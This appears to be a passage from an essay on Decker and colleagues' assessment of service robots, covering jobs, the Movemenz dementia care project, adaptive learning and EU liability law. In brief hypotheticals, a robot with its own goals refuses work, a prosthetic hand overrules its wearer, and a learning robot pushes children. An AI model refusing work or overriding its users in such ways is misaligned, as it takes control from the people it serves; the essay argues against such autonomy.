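Decker and colleagues conclude that service robots are more likely to put pressure on workers with a medium level of education than on those in simple, low-paid jobs, because low wages make robots a bad investment even when a task is easy to automate. They give the example of care, where employers have little reason to replace carers with machines as long as pay is low and foreign workers fill the vacancies.

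This differs from the view Ott, one of the three authors, took in her own paper five years earlier, where she expected robots to replace only low-skilled workers. It also fits awkwardly with the equation, which pairs robots with low-skilled labour. If the number of workers stays the same, more robots lower medium-skilled pay relative to low-skilled pay only when ρ is greater than θ, meaning that robots compete more closely with medium-skilled workers than with low-skilled ones. Ott and her co-authors do not say that ρ is greater than θ. They base their conclusion on the comparison of costs, and it could change once robots become cheap.

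Workers may lose their jobs even if the robot only assists them. Decker and his co-authors mention that cooperation with robots could make people so much more efficient that half the jobs in a service disappear. Whether that happens depends on how much more of the service customers want when the gain in efficiency lowers its price.

The second conclusion is that nobody can validly assess service robotics as a whole, because services differ too much in quality, surroundings, staff training and the design of the machines. Researchers therefore have to study individual robots in their context of action. Each study should examine what customers expect and can afford, the skills and pay of current staff, how many other workers are available, the provider's profits and obligations, and the robot's abilities and cost. Such a study can lead to advice on how to design a robot's controls or who should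 be liable for a shared task.

This is sound advice for a nursing home or a manufacturer, but it is not enough for a labour ministry, which has to plan retraining and unemployment insurance for the whole country and cannot wait for a study of every robot. The ministry also cannot add up the studies' results, because a cleaner who loses one job may find another at a firm that nobody examined. The work was also slow. In 2011 the group expected its results in January 2013, and the 2012 editorial postponed them to summer 2013. In the 2017 paper, three of the seven still described their work as preparation for the case studies.

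A workable compromise would be to choose cases by how many people do the work, state the conditions under which each result holds, and check regularly whether wages and robot prices still meet them. The paper's list of criteria would suit this well. Singling out medium-skilled workers goes further than the paper's second conclusion allows. But a cautious general statement like this is probably what a ministry needs, provided someone tests it.

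### Sales and jobs since 2017

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the usual sales figures. According to its latest release, reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. That is more than three times the 2011 group's total for all years up to 2010. The comparison is rough because the IFR surveys a changing sample of suppliers, and the IFR itself strongly discourages comparing its reports.

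In 2011 the group reported predictions that service robots would match the huge impact of industrial robots. Professional service robots have not caught up in number, as factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Consumers, however, bought almost 34.2 million robots that year, mainly for household tasks. The group considered the home the most difficult setting, but simple robots that need little from their owners have sold easily there.

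The sales figures also cast doubt on the idea that low wages keep robots out. Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of professional sales in 2025, and cleaning robots, mostly for floors, were the third-largest group. Much of this work is simple and badly paid. One explanation, from the paper's own cost model, is that cheaper robots make more automation worthwhile. More firms also rent robots now, which spares them the large initial payment.

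Another explanation is that employers cannot find staff. IFR's *service robots see global growth boom* names staff shortages as a key driver of sales in 2024, and idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), a release about the yearbook that Fraunhofer IPA helps write, also mentions a shortage of skilled workers and an ageing population. A robot that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work, at least at first. But an industry association has an interest in describing its products this way, and sales figures cannot show what happened to the staff.

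In a 2021 working paper, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka examined nursing homes in Japan, where some regions subsidised care robots more generously than others. These differences in subsidies helped them separate the effect of the robots from the possibility that growing homes buy more of them. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload.

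This is evidence that robots can complement care workers and that care homes with robots will not necessarily employ fewer people. It comes from a country with a severe shortage of carers and public funding for the robots, so it may not hold where staff are easier to find. The additional jobs were on flexible contracts and nurses' pay fell, and a ministry that counted only jobs would miss both.

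## Care technology and learning robots, 2013 to today

The Japanese homes had subsidies for buying care robots. In Germany, companies were already selling the first devices for people with dementia, but few people used them. Weinberger and Decker (2015) suspected in *Technische Unterstützung für Menschen mit Demenz* that these devices did not yet meet the demand well enough.

Decker and his ITAS colleagues tried a different approach in Movemenz, a two-year project funded by the federal research ministry. Weinberger, Krings and colleagues (2018) call it demand-led development in *Mobiles, selbstbestimmtes Leben von Menschen mit Demenz im Quartier*. Researchers first study what the people in a particular nursing home need, and only then ask developers what might help. Constructive TA, an older method in which researchers work alongside a development project, would begin after this stage.

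### Ten days in a nursing home

The project began with ten days of what Decker called "silent observation". The researchers spent more than 70 hours in the corridors and dining areas and on the terrace of a home with 50 residents, and followed some of them on walks and shopping trips. They stayed out of the bedrooms. Some carers felt that the researchers were checking on them, and winning their trust took time.

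The team then interviewed six residents, the home's managers and the local mayor, who said that the residents and the town got on very well but conceded that hardly anyone used the playground for senior citizens. The researchers also held focus groups with carers, volunteers and relatives. They planned a fourth with people from the neighbourhood, but only one person agreed to come, so they interviewed her alone and dropped their questions about how neighbours could help residents get out more.

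The observers had expected many residents to go out, since the doors were open and a small park with a stream was nearby. Only one of the 50 took walks alone. Another went shopping, three went out with relatives, and the other 45 stayed inside and went up and down the corridors.

Many of the home's problems came from a lack of time. Carers pushed residents in wheelchairs who could still have walked, because walking took too long. At night a single carer looked after all 50 people and didn't know what someone wanted until she or he reached the room. One resident rang every few minutes because he wanted company, so the carers took longer and longer to come. Other needs were easier for an engineer to meet. For example, relatives complained that the brake cables on walking frames stuck out and caught on bushes.

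### Who wants what

In his 2017 slides, Decker summed up the conflict between the three main groups. Relatives want the best possible therapy and safety. Carers also want good therapy but are short of time. People with dementia want therapy and an independent life, and feel patronised.

In the interviews, people within each group wanted different things, and some had not made up their minds. Residents said they stayed indoors because their relatives would worry, but the relatives in the focus group agreed that residents should be able to go out alone. The relatives disagreed about GPS tracking. One man was in favour as long as families could switch it off. Another relative hated the idea of surveillance, but became unsure when she imagined her mother lost in the street. Carers worried about making decisions without consulting residents, for instance by putting them to bed early.

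### From needs to devices

The researchers turned their observations into short scenes and gave them to developers at a workshop. In one scene, a carer makes four trips to take residents in wheelchairs out to the terrace, and explains the same thing each time. The developers suggested wheelchairs that follow a carer as a swarm. Their other ideas included walking frames that come when called, a robot dog for walks, and floors with glowing footprints that encourage people to take longer steps.

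Carers discussed the ideas at a second workshop, and then carers and developers worked on them together. The project report describes three options in detail:

- a walking frame that encourages residents to move, so that they stay mobile in the home for as long as possible
- the *Hummel* (bumblebee), also called a guardian angel, which should let people with dementia explore the outside world on their own terms and without stigma
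- the swarm wheelchairs, with which residents could go on outings together

Alongside the workshops, a round table of experts in technology, ethics, law, nursing science and psychology met five times to comment on the needs and the options. The round table resembled the expert groups of the Europäische Akademie, except that its experts had to respond to what others had seen and heard in the home.

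Movemenz is therefore a partial answer to the charge that experts alone decide. Carers helped to choose the options, and the observations corrected the researchers' assumption that residents longed to be outdoors. The residents had the least say. The home's management selected the six who gave interviews, and none of them named a concrete need. Two could not imagine technical help, and one wanted none. The later workshops included developers and carers but no residents. Such limited involvement is hard to avoid when people have advanced dementia, which is a good reason to observe them as well as question them.

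The project also decided in advance to look for technical help with mobility. The nursing scientists at the round table argued that their field already knew the main problems and many solutions, but lacked the structures and money to apply them. A second carer at night might have done more for the residents than any of the three devices, but the project's last workshop had to produce a technical specification. Two of the three options concern trips outside, which hardly any resident made. The home's former director said, however, that many residents would like to go out but are afraid of falling or getting lost.

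In *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen*, a review essay on three books about robots, Decker (2022) finds a similar fault in how governments fund care robots. If a project's application already specifies a robot arm on a bed, users can suggest changes to the arm, but nobody can conclude that the home needs a different robot or none. The developers may then complete the project successfully but build something that doesn't help with care. He notes that Japan, after years of promoting humanoid and animal-like robots, has turned to improving wheelchairs and beds. The Movemenz options are also plainer than humanoid or animal-like robots.

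Weinberger and colleagues ask whether two years of preparation is a luxury when product cycles are much shorter, and answer that understanding the place of use should come first. They expect carers to accept devices developed this way and the market to take them up, but their project stopped at a specification and so could not show this. KIT describes a related project, QuartrBack, that came closer to practical use. It combined a network of volunteers with location technology and an emergency service for people with dementia, and ITAS studied the consequences.

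### Why service robots have to learn

A swarm wheelchair would have to cope with different carers, corridors and residents. Decker discusses this problem in "Adaptive Robotik und Verantwortung" (Adaptive robotics and responsibility), his chapter in the law volume *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, edited by Gless and Seelmann (2016).

Decker's example is a cleaning robot in a railway station, another place that nobody can rebuild to suit a robot. An expert could program the robot with the floor plan, the timetable and the usual paths of passengers, but that is expensive, and the expert would have to return whenever something changed. The alternative is an adaptive robot, which makes its own map and learns where people walk. He concludes that service robots will not spread widely unless they can learn.

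What a robot may safely learn depends on its job, as his three cases show.

Museums tested robot guides as early as the late 1990s, and one team reported that its robot would often have got stuck if it couldn't revise its maps and plans. Visitors may enjoy an unexpected route, especially if the robot is itself an exhibit. But in a Japanese shopping centre, children blocked an information robot, kicked it and bent its arm. As a first remedy, the robot moved away from unsupervised groups of children and towards people taller than 1.40 metres. Decker points out that a robot learning by trial and error how to continue its task might also learn to push the children back.

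A self-driving car could learn from every other car of the same model. Cars in snowy regions would then become the best at driving on snow, and might pass on a driving style that is normal in Scandinavia but frightening to a driver in Spain. Decker also doubts that people want their car to behave slightly differently every morning.

The third case is a prosthetic hand that learns which nerve signals stand for which movements. Suppose its software also protects public property. The hand would rightly stop its wearer from smashing a bus shelter window out of malice, but it would wrongly stop the same wearer, when trapped in a bus, from breaking a window to escape. Decker asks whether anyone would accept a hand that can overrule its wearer.

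The answer should probably be no. A broken shelter costs some money, but the other mistake could kill the wearer. The law can punish vandals without such a hand, and the 2001 principle that people set the ends also counts against it.

### If-then code and neural networks

An expert can find out why a conventionally programmed robotic hand closed by reading the code, which might contain the rule that the hand closes if the sensors in the thumb and index finger both detect contact. An artificial neural network has no such rule to read. It turns sensor data into commands to the hand by passing signals through connected nodes, and training changes the weights that determine how strongly each signal counts. An expert who inspects the network sees only these weights, so Decker treats it as a black box.

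This is less true than it was in 2016. Researchers can now identify patterns inside some networks that correspond to particular concepts, and can partly trace how these lead to an output. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo. They taught these ideas to four grandmasters, who then solved related positions better. But such methods explain only parts of what a network does. They might help an inspector find out why a robot's hand closed, but they cannot yet show that it will never close at the wrong moment. People therefore still have to test the robot's behaviour, as Decker concluded.

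AlphaGo is also his main example of learning. Its developers trained it on 30 million moves from human games, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. It then played thousands of games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Professionals at first took some of its moves for mistakes.

Decker's general point in his 2017 slides was that the system's action lay outside the range experts expected, so they would have judged it an error beforehand. This makes it difficult to approve what a robot has learned. Computer scientists understand the learning method but cannot say whether an action is good nursing or good driving, while nurses and drivers can judge the action but cannot tell what else has changed in the network.

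The comparison with Go is limited because a game ends with a winner, so everyone could see afterwards that the strange moves had worked. If a care robot lifts a patient in an unfamiliar way and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the method was better or the patient was lucky. Most surprises from a care robot would also presumably be ordinary mistakes. Decker himself concludes that tolerance for surprise depends on the context, and that serious uses leave little room for it.

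### When may a robot use what it has learned?

Decker considers four arrangements, the first of them in the 2017 slides and the others in the chapter:

- The robot learns only in the laboratory. This is the most cautious choice, but the robot cannot adapt to its user.
- The robot learns in the background while it works, but does not act on the results. At the next maintenance, people who know the job judge the new behaviour, and specialists check that the network has not lost any old skills. A test track is enough for driving on snow, whereas a prosthesis needs its wearer.
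- Robots of the same type pool what they have learned. The manufacturer analyses it and installs the same update in all of them. A prosthetic hand could get a new grip in this way, as long as the wearer's own nerve signals still trigger it.
- The robot learns freely and acts at once, but only in a narrow area such as choosing a route through an exhibition. Its designers must make sure that this learning cannot affect anything more critical, and a recorder should log its actions and the changes to its network.

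He admits that learning in the background sounds absurd to machine learning researchers, since it gives up the quick adaptation that made learning attractive. The delay matters most in care, because a person with dementia may change a lot between two services of the robot. Developers have mostly settled on central training with regular updates, which is close to the third arrangement. Some current AI systems also adapt by storing notes about a user while the network stays the same, so an inspector would have to check the notes as well as the weights.

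The chapter covers responsibility less fully than its title suggests. For pooled learning, Decker says manufacturers would have to develop the tests and involve experts on the spot. He leaves the question of who is responsible for individual or free learning to a separate study. Some of the lawyers in the volume go further. According to Gless and Seelmann's summary of his chapter, Herbert Zech suggests three long-term schemes: liability without fault for manufacturers, liability without fault for users with compulsory insurance, or accident insurance in place of liability.

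### What EU law now requires

The EU has since adopted rules for products that go on learning after sale, which come close to Decker's fourth arrangement. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system can describe in advance how the system may change through learning. Changes within that description need no new approval, but a substantial unplanned change requires a new assessment. The provider must also make the system keep logs and monitor it in use. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.

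The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more concrete about robots. A machine whose behaviour develops by itself must not go beyond its defined task and space of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must record data on its decisions, which could be seen as a form of the black box discussed by the 2001 group's successors. Road vehicles have their own approval rules.

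Decker wanted a nurse or prosthesis wearer to judge each new behaviour, but neither law requires this. A manufacturer can meet a limit on movement and still produce a robot that handles patients roughly.

The new Product Liability Directive settles much of what he left open about damage. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. If the technology is so complex that the injured person can hardly prove a defect, the court can presume one where it is likely. The 2001 study had proposed easing the burden of proof in a similar way, but for claims against the robot's keeper.

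Decker notes that a prosthetic hand would still pose a problem if it took its signals directly from the brain, because people might not be able to tell whether an odd movement came from something the hand had learned or from a new signal in the wearer's brain. The manufacturer would naturally blame the wearer.

### Doctors, drivers and carers

In his 2022 essay, Decker distinguishes weak from strong autonomy, much as the 2001 study had distinguished technical from personal autonomy. He argues that robots should not have strong autonomy, because a robot that set its own goals might refuse to work and would then no longer be a tool.

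He adds that autonomous technology is not inventive, whereas a person can improvise, for example by opening a beer bottle with a folding ruler. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of AlphaGo, which found moves no human had taught it. It is also less plausible now that AI agents write their own programs and combine tools in ways nobody specified. The point about ends is stronger, because AlphaGo found a new way to win but did not choose to play Go.

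The essay also returns to the data that adaptive robots collect, which can include a person's movements, breaks, and good and bad days. The robot's operator then knows a great deal about the worker or patient. The best sequence of movements that the robot and the worker find together can also become the standard for the worker's performance.

Software now reads some X-ray images better than doctors do, but the doctor remains responsible for the decision. Decker sees a gradual reversal of the burden of proof, because a doctor who disagrees with the software has to explain why. He raised this issue with about 1,000 online listeners in November 2023, according to *Robots, artificial intelligence and humans* (2023), a notice from acatech, the German academy of engineering.

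Asking doctors for reasons when they disagree with the software can be reasonable, particularly if the software is usually right. But doctors who agree don't have to give any, so agreeing is always quicker and safer. A hospital could reduce the pressure to agree by asking doctors to record their own finding before they see the software's, or to justify a sample of the cases in which they agreed.

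In the same talk, Decker maintained, as in the 2001 study, that robots can assist carers but not replace them, because robots lack empathy, though the notice has a cautious "(yet)" on this point. He also said it was unsettled whether the driver or the manufacturer is liable for self-driving cars. The question is less open for someone injured in Germany, where a car's keeper is normally liable without fault and must be insured. The dispute is mainly about whether the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer.

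Handing control back to a driver is a separate difficulty. In his 2022 talk in Wuppertal, Decker quoted an expert forum on autonomous systems, which said that an emergency stop is not enough and that the handover must be orderly, transparent and suited to the situation. A robot vacuum can switch itself off, but a car on a motorway has to keep driving safely until the driver is ready to take over.
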